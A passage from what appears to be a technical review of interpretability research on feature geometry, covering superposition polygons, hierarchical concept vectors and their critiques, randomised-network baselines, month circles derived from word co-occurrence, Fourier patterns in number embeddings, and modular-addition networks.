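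For the steps that training did take, the main check is whether λ rises when the loss falls. Without the c terms, the formula allows a change to a lower-loss shape only if that shape has a larger λ, and every observed step met this condition. When Chen and colleagues included the c terms, they found a likely Bayesian counterpart for all but two of the steps. Those two involve squares with several dead corners, where the formula predicts the change at so few examples that small errors in λ or c could remove the prediction.

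So the experiments did not contradict the hypothesis, but they tested it only weakly. Among the 18 families, a lower loss almost always goes with a larger λ. Training tends to lower the loss, so nearly any step between these shapes would be consistent with the hypothesis, whether or not it is true. The values of λ for the squares are also noisy estimates. The same method gave 9.9 for one kind of pentagon whose exact value is 8.5. A network in which some shape had both a lower loss and a smaller λ than another would provide a stronger test, because training could then take a step that contradicts the hypothesis.

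### Beyond toy networks

Elhage and colleagues warned from the start that the geometry seemed almost too elegant and was probably at least partly a peculiarity of their toy network. In real data, some features are more common or more important than others, and many occur together. In the team's experiments, each of these conditions distorted the polygons or broke them up.

Nobody can see a polygon directly in a space with thousands of dimensions, so they also defined a measure of how much room each feature has:

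D_i = |W_i|² / Σⱼ (Ŵ_i·W_j)²,

where Ŵ_i is the arrow W_i scaled to length 1. A feature with a dimension to itself has a D of 1. In a pentagon, five features share two dimensions and each has a D of 2/5. When they trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at such fractions, including 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles and 3/4 for tetrahedra.

In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) explain why the values cluster. They trained 3,200 toy networks, each with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions. In almost every network, the D values added up to nearly the number of dimensions, so the features used all the available room. The researchers also proved that if the total exactly equals the number of dimensions, the features must divide into groups that do not interfere with one another. Within each group, the arrows form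 a tight frame, meaning that together they extend equally far in every direction of the space they share.

Regular polygons, tetrahedra and the other shapes from the earlier work are all tight frames, but so are many irregular arrangements. Four arrows of equal length at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form one, and so do four at 0, 30, 90 and 120 degrees, although the second set has far more interference. Full use of the available room therefore narrows the possible shapes but does not guarantee a square. Ivanov and colleagues give a further test that identifies the exact shape from the weights.

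Their mathematical tools work on the weights of any network, but the proof that regular groups must form depends on the network's capacity being fully used. They have confirmed this only in toy networks. Some statistical patterns in the weights of large models suggest that their features may also fall into separate groups, but nobody has measured this directly. They say their results are especially clean because the toy network is an autoencoder, which a language model is not.

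Ivanov and colleagues also distinguish two reasons why features might share dimensions in a real model. Unrelated features that rarely occur together can share them to save room, as the six inputs do in the toy network. Other features may share them because they are related, as the days of the week are. The toy polygons can arise only for the first reason. Swapping any two features leaves the loss unchanged, so nothing determines which feature goes to which corner. A need to save room might therefore put twelve months on a ring, but it would not put them in calendar order. Karkada and colleagues trace that order to the statistics of text.

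## Simplices and right angles among concepts: a fit that random data also gives

The toy network's arrows were confined to a plane, so it was notable that five of them formed a regular pentagon. In a space with thousands of dimensions, however, some shapes arise almost automatically. Any three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and any four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. Mathematicians call triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional counterparts simplices.

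In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) reported that language models represent categories as simplices, and that the vector for a concept such as "animal" is at right angles to the vector from "animal" to "mammal". Other researchers soon found the same geometric patterns using meaningless lists of words.

### Why a hierarchy might produce right angles

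A language model has an output vector for every token it can produce. To predict the next token, it takes the dot product of its final activation h with each output vector g and makes that token's probability proportional to exp(h·g). The ratio of the probabilities of "dog" and "cat" therefore depends only on h·(g_dog − g_cat).

Park and colleagues define the vector for "animal", ℓ_animal, by what happens when an experimenter adds it to h. Animal words should become more likely, but the ratio of "dog" to "cat" should stay the same. Adding ℓ_animal changes the logarithm of that ratio by ℓ_animal·(g_dog − g_cat), which must then be zero. All animal words must therefore have the same product with ℓ_animal, and so must all other words, whose shared value can be set to zero by moving the origin. With a suitable choice of length,

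ℓ_animal·g = |ℓ_animal|² for animal words, and 0 for all others.

Adding ℓ_animal should not favour mammals over other animals either. From this requirement, Park and colleagues prove that

ℓ_animal·(ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0.

The vector for "mammal" is then the vector for "animal" plus a refining vector at right angles to it. They also prove that the vectors for categories such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile form a simplex if the model can set the categories' probabilities freely. These results follow from the definition, so the experiments had to show that real models contain vectors that at least roughly satisfy it.

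### Whitening and estimation

Angles change when the axes are rescaled, so Park and colleagues first had to choose a scale. They used a step called whitening:

g = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ − γ_mean).

Here γ is a token's original output vector, γ_mean is the average over the vocabulary, and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The formula subtracts the average, then shrinks directions with a large spread and stretches those with a small spread until the spread is equal in every direction. The model's predictions stay the same if the activations undergo the opposite change.

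*The Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) introduced the rescaling to put concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its gender, at right angles. The right angles discussed here, between concepts and their refinements, disappeared when Park and colleagues left out the rescaling.

They took their categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. For each category, they looked for a direction along which its words lie far from zero and close together:

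direction ∝ Cov(g_w)⁻¹ mean(g_w),

where g_w stands for the whitened vectors of the category's own words. They then set the vector's length to the average distance of those words along this direction. They did this for 593 noun and 364 verb categories in Gemma-2B, an open model with about 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions.

### The same pictures from opposites and nonsense

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the published code on other word lists. One list divided emotion words into categories such as joy, sadness and anger. The researchers expected joy and sadness to point in opposite directions, but the joy words were spread around zero on the sadness axis. Another list had five invented categories, the first containing words such as "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus". This list produced the same right angles and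 simplices as the real animal categories. The animal categories also produced them when the researchers replaced Gemma's output vectors with random ones.

The nonsense categories are a more serious problem for the original claim than the emotions. Joy and sadness are opposites, but both words fit many of the same sentences, so their output vectors need not point in opposite directions. In a reply in the comments on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense*, an earlier version of the critique, one of the original authors reported a cosine of 0.22 between the two vectors (a right angle would give 0). The cosine between random vectors in 2,048 dimensions typically differs from zero by only 1/√2048, or about 0.02, so the vectors for joy and sadness are much more alike than random vectors would be.

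The simplices are weaker evidence, because almost any small set of categories would form one. In the same comments, a reader who drew tokens at random from Gemma's vocabulary also got simplices, though their corners were closer to the centre than those of the animals. The corners' distance from the centre and how tightly a category's words cluster at its corner might therefore be informative, even though the shape is not.

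### Six tokens in six dimensions

Golechha and colleagues argue that whitening can force the right angles. Suppose a model has as many dimensions as tokens, so that its output vectors form the rows of a square table. Suppose also that no output vector is a mixture of the others, and that we leave out the subtraction of the average for now. Whitening gives every direction the same spread, which makes the columns equally long and puts them at right angles to one another. Because the table is square, the same must then be true of the rows, so each token's vector is at right angles to every other token's, whatever the vectors were before whitening.

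Their example has six tokens, a to f. They call a, b and c "bleggs" and the rest "rubes", and a is also the only "lant". If each vector has length 1 and we use averages as concept vectors, then

ℓ_blegg = (a + b + c)/3 and ℓ_lant = a,

ℓ_blegg·ℓ_lant = 1/3 and ℓ_blegg·ℓ_blegg = 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3,

so ℓ_blegg·(ℓ_lant − ℓ_blegg) = 0.

"Blegg" is at right angles to its refinement, although neither word means anything. Subtracting the average would put the six vectors about 102 degrees apart instead of 90, but both products would then be 1/6, so their difference would still be zero.

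Gemma has 125 times as many tokens as dimensions, so whitening cannot force this result exactly. The critics reply that it should still hold approximately, since random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly at right angles. That explains only part of the result, because if a parent vector p and a child vector c are unrelated, equally long and at right angles, then p·(c − p) = −|p|², and the cosine between p and c − p is −0.71 rather than the 0 of a right angle. The blegg result also depends on the lists being nested, so that every lant is also counted as a blegg.

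### What survives better baselines

The author who replied to the critique agreed that the paper's first version lacked sufficient baselines. The next version added several, which measure the cosine between a parent's vector and the difference between the child and parent vectors.

| Output vectors | Words used to estimate each category | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Real | All its words | Near 0 |
| Real, with a random category as parent | All its words | Far from 0 |
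| Shuffled among the words | All its words | Near 0 |
| Shuffled among the words | A separate random 70% | About −0.2 |
| Real | A separate random 70% | Near 0 |

The first shuffled baseline supports the critics. Shuffling makes "mammal" as arbitrary a category as "blegg", yet the right angles remain because every mammal word is still on the list of animals. Park and colleagues broke this nesting by drawing a separate 70% of the words for each category. The blegg arithmetic predicts that, for shuffled vectors, the cosine should fall to about −0.24 if a child category has half of its parent's words, which is close to what they found. The cosine for the real vectors stayed near zero, which nesting alone can't explain.

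They also estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and multiplied it by the vectors of the other 30%. The product divided by |ℓ|² should be 1 for members of the category and 0 for other words. The held-out members were near 1 and random words near 0, but after shuffling, the held-out members were also near 0.

This is the best evidence in the paper, and it probably also explains the surviving right angles. If the words in a category share a large component, any large sample of them gives nearly the same vector, so using different samples for parent and child makes little difference. Related categories such as mammal and bird also had similar vectors, and shuffling removed that similarity. Gemma's output vectors therefore reflect WordNet's hierarchy, although the simplices were poor evidence of it.

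A steering test in the same paper adds little evidence. Adding the difference between the "animal" and "plant" vectors to the final activation shifted the log-odds between plant and animal words by 5.1 on average, and those between mammal and reptile words by only −0.06. Individual mammal and reptile pairs did move, with a standard deviation of 1.2. But the final activation feeds directly into the output, so for any input the shift is ℓ·(g₁ − g₀), the dot product of the added vector with the difference between the two words' output vectors. The test therefore remeasures the output vectors and involves none of the network's earlier computation.

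### A hierarchy from word co-occurrence

A fit that beats a shuffled baseline does not explain why the vectors reflect the hierarchy. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, propose that the hierarchy in the vectors comes from how often words appear near one another. They found that, after correcting for how common each word is, co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with the distance between words in WordNet's tree.

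Four words are enough to show how this produces a hierarchy. "Flower" and "tree" are plants, and "bird" and "fish" are animals. Let the co-occurrence score be f₀ for a word with itself, f₂ for two words of the same kind, and f₄ for a plant and an animal. Embedding models such as word2vec arrange words so that the products of their vectors approximate these scores. The spread along the direction that separates plants from animals is then proportional to

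f₀ + f₂ − 2f₄,

and the spread along the direction that separates flower from tree is proportional to f₀ − f₂. The first is larger whenever f₂ is larger than f₄. Principal component analysis should therefore find the broad division before the finer ones, and Nava and Wyart prove that the same order holds in larger trees with two branches at every fork.

They checked this on many small trees taken from WordNet. In both word2vec embeddings and Gemma's output vectors, the leading directions matched the predicted ones much better than they did after the researchers shuffled the words. This prediction is more demanding than predicting a right angle, because it specifies which divisions come first.

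They then applied Park's test to vectors built only from the fitted co-occurrence curve. The cosines between parents and refinements were close to zero, and shuffling the parents again moved them well away from zero. These vectors have no mechanism for handling categories, and no model used them to predict a word, yet they pass the same shuffling test as Gemma.

Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry may be useful to a model but does not arise because it is useful. Their evidence does not establish the second claim. They built the fitted vectors from distances in WordNet's tree, so the test shows that similarity falling with distance is enough to produce the right angles, whatever makes it fall. Their theory covers word2vec, and they have not extended it to transformer training. A direct test would train language models on text in which co-occurrence and category membership disagree, for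 example because words for mammals appear near words for plants more often than near words for birds.

### Steering inside the network

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, asked whether models use hierarchical directions in their middle layers. For prompts such as "Osaka is part of", they approximated the network's computation from "Osaka" to "Japan" with a linear map and derived a direction for each parent from it. They tested the directions on held-out branches, for instance fitting on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and testing on Asia and Africa.

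In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions identified the right parent in 52% to 93% of cases, depending on the subject. The researchers then steered the model on prompts such as "Paris is part of". They subtracted the direction for France from the activations at "Paris", added the one for Germany, and checked whether "Germany" became more probable than "France". Such interventions succeeded in 35% to 67% of cases. Steering at "Paris" is a more informative test than steering the last activation, because the network has to carry the change to the end of the prompt before it can affect the answer.

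Decoding and steering often gave different results. In Qwen3 14B, the directions for organisms identified the right parent 80% of the time, but steering along them worked only 12% of the time. Directions learned on one subject, such as places, often decoded parents in another, such as people, but mostly failed to steer there. Someone relying on decoding alone would therefore have inferred a general code for hierarchy that the models do not seem to use. Even the successful interventions tested only individual directions, so they do not show whether right angles between a concept and its refinement matter to the computation.

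Sakata and colleagues also report that the directions for different subjects form similar shapes. The average distance is 1.88 between hierarchical subjects and 4.87 between hierarchical subjects and ordinary collections of nouns. This baseline is weaker than it looks because the hierarchical shapes consist of directions that had passed through the fitted maps, while the nouns' shapes consist of unprocessed activations. The processing might therefore account for some of the difference. Fitting the same maps to shuffled parents would be a fairer comparison.

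### Dead salmon and untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to track the people's emotions. Some spots matched by chance because the researchers had tested so many without correcting for the number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from neural networks. Researchers have used probes and sparse autoencoders (which break activations down into many candidate features) to produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and such networks can even pass some intervention tests.

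The paper's own experiments compare trained networks with randomised copies. Linear probes on every layer of BERT, a language model, predicted whether film reviews were positive much better than chance. None did significantly better than the same probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. In a test on parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers significantly outperformed those on the random copies. Random layers preserve some of their input, so a probe can recover information that the network never computed.

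A third experiment kept the trained token vectors of a small model, Pythia-160m, and randomised only the layers above them. Linear probes explained about 45% of the variation in places' locations using the token vectors alone, and 38% using the output of the randomised layers. Probes on the last trained layers did significantly better than probes on the randomised ones. This control separated what the layers had learned from what the token vectors already contained, which a comparison with guessing could not do.

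*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured error, then report the uncertainty and compare the result with explicit alternatives. If they run the same analysis on B randomised networks and m of them score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

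p = (1 + m)/(B + 1).

Twenty randomised networks are enough to reach 0.048 if none of them matches the real network.

A low p-value means the result would have been unlikely without whatever the randomisation destroyed, but it does not distinguish between explanations that all depend on what was destroyed. In the paper's example, a network copies an input X, which is 0 or 1, to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either copy is 1. Someone could explain the output by saying that the answer travels through only A, only B, or both. All three accounts predict every output correctly and would easily beat a baseline of random networks. Setting A to 1 while X is 0 makes the output 1, which rules out the account that uses only B, and the same intervention on B rules out the account that uses only A.

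## Circles of months and repeating patterns in numbers: what training data contributes

Nava and Wyart's explanation of hierarchies extends an earlier one by Karkada and colleagues, who derive the circle of months from word counts. The months are the simpler case because they are evenly spaced and January follows December. We can derive the circle by hand, and then ask which change in the text should destroy it.

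### From intervals to a circle

Let P_i be the frequency of word i, and P_ij the frequency with which words i and j occur within 16 words of each other. Karkada and colleagues combine them into a score,

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j),

which is zero if the two words meet exactly as often as chance predicts and positive if they meet more often. As in the example of plants and animals, the products between the vectors of a simple embedding model approximate these scores.

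Suppose the score for two months depends only on the number of months between them. January and February then have the same score as November and December, or December and January. The 12 by 12 table of scores is then a circulant matrix, which means each row is the row above moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front.

An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. Each coordinate of the embedding is an eigenvector multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, as long as the embedding has enough dimensions and no eigenvalue is negative. To find the eigenvectors here, give each month j the value cos(2πkj/12), a wave that rises and falls k times a year. If C(d) is the score for months d steps apart, multiplying by the matrix gives month i the value

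Σ_d C(d) cos(2πk(i + d)/12) = [Σ_d C(d) cos(2πkd/12)] · cos(2πki/12),

where d runs over the twelve steps from −5 to 6. The sine terms cancel because a month d steps ahead has the same score as one d steps behind. The wave therefore comes back unchanged except for the factor in square brackets, which is its eigenvalue λ_k. The matching sine wave has the same eigenvalue, so month i gets the pair of coordinates

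√(λ_k/6) cos(2πki/12) and √(λ_k/6) sin(2πki/12).

For k = 1, these place the twelve months on a circle in calendar order. For k = 2, the months go around the circle twice in a year, so January and July share a point.

The symmetry guarantees the waves but doesn't determine which is largest. If months half a year apart had the highest scores, the wave with k = 2 could be the largest, and a plot of the two leading components would show six points instead of twelve. The usual circle also depends on scores that fall as the interval between months grows.

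In English Wikipedia they fall roughly exponentially. Suppose each further month multiplies the score by q, and add up the contributions from both directions round the year and from earlier and later years. Apart from a constant, the eigenvalues are then

λ_k = (1 − q²) / (1 − 2q cos(2πk/12) + q²).

If the score halves with each month, q is 0.5, λ₁ is 0.75/0.384 = 1.95 and λ₂ is 0.75/0.75 = 1. The amplitudes are the square roots of these values, 1.40 and 1, so the second wave is 72% as large as the first. If the score declines more slowly, at q = 0.8, the second wave is 55% as large. The second wave bends the flat circle into a saddle, which researchers call a "Pringle" after the crisp.

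*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) reports eigenvalues measured on a smaller sample of Wikipedia. The two largest are 2.17 and 1.59, for k = 1, and the next two are 0.88 and 0.76, for k = 2. Averaging each pair and taking the square root of the ratio makes the second wave 66% as large as the first, not far from the example. Under perfect symmetry the two values in each pair would be equal, so the gap between 2.17 and 1.59 shows that real text follows the rule only approximately. The predicted positions of the months still matched the measured ones with an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 after shuffling the labels.

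Some departures from the theory are easy to explain. "May" is usually a verb, and Storan and colleagues kept only the 3,129 of its 19,115 occurrences that looked like dates. Karkada and colleagues applied similar mathematics to the years of history, which form an open curve because they don't wrap round. The curve from Wikipedia has kinks at the two world wars because articles about the wars mention those years so often that the score no longer depends only on the interval.

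These embeddings are calculated directly from the word counts. Earlier work by Karkada and others found that training word2vec leads to nearly the same result, but there is no such derivation for transformers. The evidence for Gemma 2 2B, an open language model, is that its activations for the months form a similar loop. The model's representation of "May" also changes with context, which the theory leaves out. Given "May" alone, the model places the month off the circle at every layer, but after the words "The month of the year is", the distortion fades from layer to layer.

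### Erasing the months' own statistics

If the circle comes from how often months occur near one another, removing those co-occurrences should destroy it. To test this, Karkada and colleagues set every month pair's entry in the table of scores to zero, as if months co-occurred only by chance, and recalculated 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. They describe the test as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur, but that would be a somewhat harsher change, because it would also remove some pairings between months and other words.

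After the researchers erased the scores, the months' new vectors still formed a circle in the right order. The products between these vectors even came close to the erased scores. On the simple account, the products should all have been zero, leaving no circle.

Their explanation is that many other words are seasonal too. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Suppose each word i has its own time of year t_i, and that its frequency at time t is

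P(i | t) = P_i (1 + g(t − t_i)),

where g is highest at zero and falls off on either side. If words otherwise occur independently, averaging over the year gives

P_ij = P_i P_j (1 + K(t_i − t_j)),

where K depends only on the time between the two words' seasons. The symmetry that the first derivation assumed now follows from a hidden variable, the time of year, which affects words throughout the vocabulary.

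An example shows why erasing the scores among the months has so little effect. Suppose N seasonal words are spread evenly over the year, and the score for any two of them is c times the cosine of the angle between their seasons. The yearly wave then has an eigenvalue of cN/2. Erasing the 144 scores among the months changes it by at most 6c. If the months are the only seasonal words, the eigenvalue is 6c and the erasure removes the wave completely. If there are 1,200 seasonal words, the eigenvalue is 600c and the erasure changes it by at most 1%. Each month's position then depends almost entirely on its scores with the other 1,188 words.

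Karkada and colleagues tested this by building tiny embeddings from the twelve months and a few helper words, again with no scores among the months. Ten seasonal helpers were enough to put the months in order. The words "one" to "seventeen" did not order them, as expected of words with no season. The researchers chose the seasonal helpers for their strong association with particular months, so this experiment shows only that such words can restore the circle. The experiment with the whole vocabulary, where they did not select words, shows that ordinary text contains enough such words to do this.

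The result counts against the simple account's claim that the circle needs co-occurrence among months, although that co-occurrence is sufficient to produce it. It doesn't count against the broader claim that word statistics produce the circle, since the helper words act through the same statistics. The broader claim is harder to refute because a defender can attribute any surviving circle to some other set of words, but the failure with number words shows that not just any words will do. A stronger test would replace every month name in the text with a randomly chosen one. This would keep the words and their grammar but break the link between months and seasons, and on Karkada's account the circle should disappear.

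Retraining experiments on language models show the same redundancy. *Rewriting History* (2025) adds or removes pretraining documents about particular facts. Adding them generally promoted learning of the fact and removing them suppressed it, but models sometimes learned a fact even after the relevant documents were gone. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) studies parts of a network such as induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. It estimates which training examples most influenced the part, then retrains the model. One run blocks the updates from those examples to test whether the part's development depends on them, and another duplicates the examples to test whether more of them promotes it. For the month circle, Karkada's results suggest that blocking only the passages that list several months would have little effect.

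### Other symmetries, and the gaps between the points

The derivation relies only on the fact that moving every month forward by the same number of places leaves the scores unchanged. Storan and colleagues prove a version for any group, a set of transformations that can be combined and undone. If a group leaves the scores for a family of words unchanged, it determines which waves can appear in the embedding, and the text determines only their sizes.

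Their new example is the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Shifting all the chords up or down in pitch, or turning them upside down, changes their co-occurrence scores fairly little. The theory therefore predicts two interleaved circles, one for major chords and one for minor, arranged in music theory's circle of fifths. The predicted positions matched the measured ones with an average cosine of 0.98, compared with 0.40 for shuffled chords.

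Stars and constellations are a less convincing case. Other researchers had found that language models represent them on a sphere. Storan and colleagues showed that the similarity of two objects' activations in one large model depends largely on the angle between them in the sky. This shows that the activations have the symmetry, but not that text produced it. They also found a rough sphere in the word counts of four observing guides, with an average cosine of 0.55 against 0.22 for shuffled objects. However, they had picked those guides from 24 astronomy books because co-occurrence in them tracked the objects' positions, so some agreement was to be expected. They caution that many families of words will have no such symmetry.

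All these derivations give the positions of particular words, but they don't imply that the points between the words mean anything. Karkada and colleagues filled the gaps between months by treating each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, and the 365 dates formed a continuous loop. Weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B seem to be different. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, examined the activations for weekday names in tens of thousands of excerpts from web text and found seven clusters with empty space between them.

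Later clock times shifted a weekday towards the next day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring weekdays were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases with no connection to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation along the ring towards the next day, the hour the model predicted hardly changed, whereas a move of equal size in another direction changed it by one to two hours. The smooth curve through the seven weekdays is therefore something researchers drew, and an account of how the arrangement forms has to explain only the seven points.

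### Numbers and their Fourier peaks

Number embeddings also contain repeating patterns, even though numbers don't wrap around as months do. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B uses its base-ten number features to add months, so these patterns matter for the calendar too. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took the numbers from 0 to 999, each of which is a single token in Llama 3, and compared the sequence of their embeddings with waves of many periods. A Fourier peak at period 10 means a pattern repeating every ten numbers stands out from patterns with slightly longer or shorter periods.

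Every system examined had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, including transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, language models with other architectures, and older word embeddings. The peaks also appeared in a plain list of how often each number occurs in the training text, with no model involved, probably because people write round numbers more often than others.

Fu and colleagues then asked whether a linear probe could recover a number's remainder after division by the period. For period 2 this means telling odd from even, and for period 10 it means finding the last digit. They tested the probes on numbers left out of the probes' training and scored them with Cohen's kappa, which for a period T is

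κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T),

written as a percentage. Guessing gives 0 and perfect accuracy gives 100. A kappa of 85 at period 10 means that the probe finds the right last digit for 86.5% of numbers.

In a controlled comparison, models of broadly similar size were trained on the same 10 billion tokens of text. The transformer reached a kappa of 96 at period 2 and 85 at period 10. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward, stayed near 0 at every period. Yet the LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer, so someone who looked only at the peaks would have concluded that the LSTM had learned last digits better.

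The two models also differed in their optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights. Training the transformer with the LSTM's optimiser lowered its kappa at period 10 from 85 to 72, which still leaves a wide gap between the models. Architecture explains much more of that gap. When Fu and colleagues added residual connections to the LSTM, so that each layer added its output to its input as in a transformer, kappa rose to 85 at period 2 and 39 at period 10. The models were trained on the same text, so the training data alone does not determine whether the last digits become separable.

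### Why a peak is not enough

Fu and colleagues explain the difference with a theorem. The numbers are sorted into ten classes by last digit, and each class has an average embedding. The total power at period 10 and its overtones (the shorter waves that also repeat every ten numbers) equals the number of embeddings multiplied by the variance among these ten averages. If the power is zero, the averages are identical, and the logistic regression used as a probe can do no better than chance.

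They state this for every linear probe, which is slightly too strong. Suppose four even numbers lie at −3, 1, 1 and 1 on a line, and four odd numbers lie at 3, −1, −1 and −1. Both classes average zero, but a cut at zero sorts six of the eight numbers correctly. But the power is necessary for probes that depend on differences between the class averages.

It is not sufficient, because it reveals nothing about how widely each class spreads around its average. To prove this, Fu and colleagues place each number n on a line at

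e(n) = Ar + Bm,

where r is the last digit and m is the number formed by the digits before it. For 347, r is 7 and m is 34. A sets the distance between the averages of neighbouring classes, and B spreads out the numbers within each class. Changing B moves all ten averages by the same amount, so it has no effect on the power at period 10.

Let A be 1. If B is 0.001, then 347 lies at 7.034 and every number ending in 7 lies between 7 and 7.1, so nine thresholds separate the ten last digits perfectly. If B is 1, then 347 lies at 41 with nine other numbers, including 338 and 356, and all ten have different last digits. Because numbers at the same position never share a last digit, a probe can be right about only one number at each position. The 1,000 numbers occupy 109 positions, so the probe's accuracy cannot exceed 10.9%, compared with 10% for guessing. The power at period 10 is still about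 a hundred times that of neighbouring periods.

In the published proof, B is more than nine times A, so the last digits cycle from 0 to 9 along the line. A linear probe for ten classes can divide a line into at most ten intervals, and a long interval contains nearly equal numbers of every digit. With B that large, the power at period 10 is barely higher than at neighbouring periods, so the example with B = 1 is closer to what happened in the LSTM.

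Real embeddings have many dimensions, and a probe can search for a direction that separates the classes. In the LSTM, numbers with the same last digit vary far more in some directions than in others, and that variation obscures the periodic signal. By a standard measure, even the best direction separated the LSTM's classes only about a hundredth as well as the transformer's.

### Retraining on altered text

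Unlike the experiment on months, the next tests by Fu and colleagues involved retraining a language model. They kept the transformer and its optimiser fixed and removed different kinds of information about numbers.

| Change | Kappa at period 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85 |
| At most 8 numbers in each segment of text | 77 |
| Text split into windows of 64 tokens | 72 |
| At most 2 numbers in each segment | 53 |
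| Windows of 8 tokens | 52 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47 |
| Only 1 number in each segment | 45 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 41 |
| Numbers replaced by a sequence of numbers from other documents | 29 |
| Each number replaced by a random one, drawn by overall frequency | About 0 |

The Fourier peaks remained after every change, including the last, which preserved nothing about numbers except how often each one appears. Those number frequencies are therefore enough to produce the peaks, but not to make the last digits separable.

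At least two sources of information contribute to separability. With only one number in each segment, no number can influence how the model processes another, so the kappa of 45 must come from the surrounding words. Numbers borrowed from other documents keep their original order but no longer fit the words around them, so the kappa of 29 must come from the sequence of numbers. Because either source produces part of the result alone, an experimenter who removed one and expected separability to disappear would wrongly conclude that the removed source did not contribute, as with the months.

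Fu and colleagues also fine-tuned two of these models on addition. The model trained on the original text learned faster than the one trained on random numbers. The geometry may not be the reason, because the second model had also missed everything else that text can teach about numbers.

### The same geometry from addition

Repeating patterns in numbers can also arise without text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch only on sums. When the numbers had up to nine digits, the models developed sharp peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, and probes for those periods were nearly perfect, with both optimisers. When every number and every sum fitted into a single token, the patterns varied from run to run and the probes stayed near chance.

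Because of how the model splits long numbers into tokens, adding them favours patterns that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. The model divides 123,456,789 into three tokens of three digits, so the last token of a sum depends only on the last tokens of the two numbers. If these are 789 and 456, the total is 1,245 and the model has to output 245. It must therefore learn addition that starts again at 1,000, which 2, 5 and 10 divide evenly. Single-token sums never wrap round, so they don't favour these periods.

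The number base also mattered. Models trained on sums in base 15 developed separable classes for periods 3, 5 and 15, while those trained in base 16 developed none. Fu and colleagues suggest that a base helps only if it splits into factors with no common divisor, such as 10 (2 × 5) or 15 (3 × 5).

The similarity between systems has been called convergent evolution, after traits such as the eyes of vertebrates and octopuses, which evolved separately under similar pressures. The comparison suits the Fourier peaks, which all the language-trained systems could have picked up from the same uneven use of numbers in text. Separable last digits are much weaker evidence of a shared cause, because a model trained only on web text and a model trained only on sums can both have them. A large language model has probably seen ordinary prose, tables of figures and worked additions, and researchers can't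 tell from its finished embeddings how much each contributed. Retraining without one source may not measure its contribution, because another can partly replace it, so researchers would also have to remove sources in combination.

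## Networks trained on modular arithmetic: rival mechanisms for the same circles

When a network is trained only on addition, researchers know exactly what its training data contained and can concentrate on how it computes. They usually choose modular addition, in which sums start again at zero on reaching a fixed number, the modulus. On a clock the modulus is 12, so five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. Many small networks trained on this task place the numbers on circles. Since 2023, researchers have disputed whether this means the networks add by turning around the circle. A similar dispute, about networks that combine permutations, led to a stricter test of explanations than ablation.

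### Adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. The model trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and learned to answer the rest correctly.

A clock is enough to follow the algorithm they inferred. Each number n becomes the point at an angle of 30n degrees, with the cosine and sine of that angle as its coordinates. To add 8 and 6, the network starts with the angles 240° and 180°, whose points are (−0.5, −0.87) and (−1, 0). It combines them with the identities

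cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B,

which give (0.5, 0.87). That is the point at 60°, or 2 on the clock. Each candidate answer then gets a score equal to the cosine of the angle between its own point and this one. The right answer, 2, scores 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87.

To widen this narrow lead, the network repeats the calculation on other circles. On a second circle each step might be 150° instead of 30°, which puts neighbouring numbers far apart. The number 8 is then at 120° and 6 is at 180°, and their sum is 300°, the position of 2. The numbers 1 and 3 each score −0.87 on this circle, so each totals 0 over both circles, while the right answer totals 2. The next-highest totals are 1 each, for 0 and 4.

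With a modulus of 113, the total score of a candidate c for the sum of a and b is

Σ_k α_k cos(w_k(a + b − c)), where w_k = 2πk/113.

The frequency k is the number of times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle, and α_k is the weight of that circle in the total.

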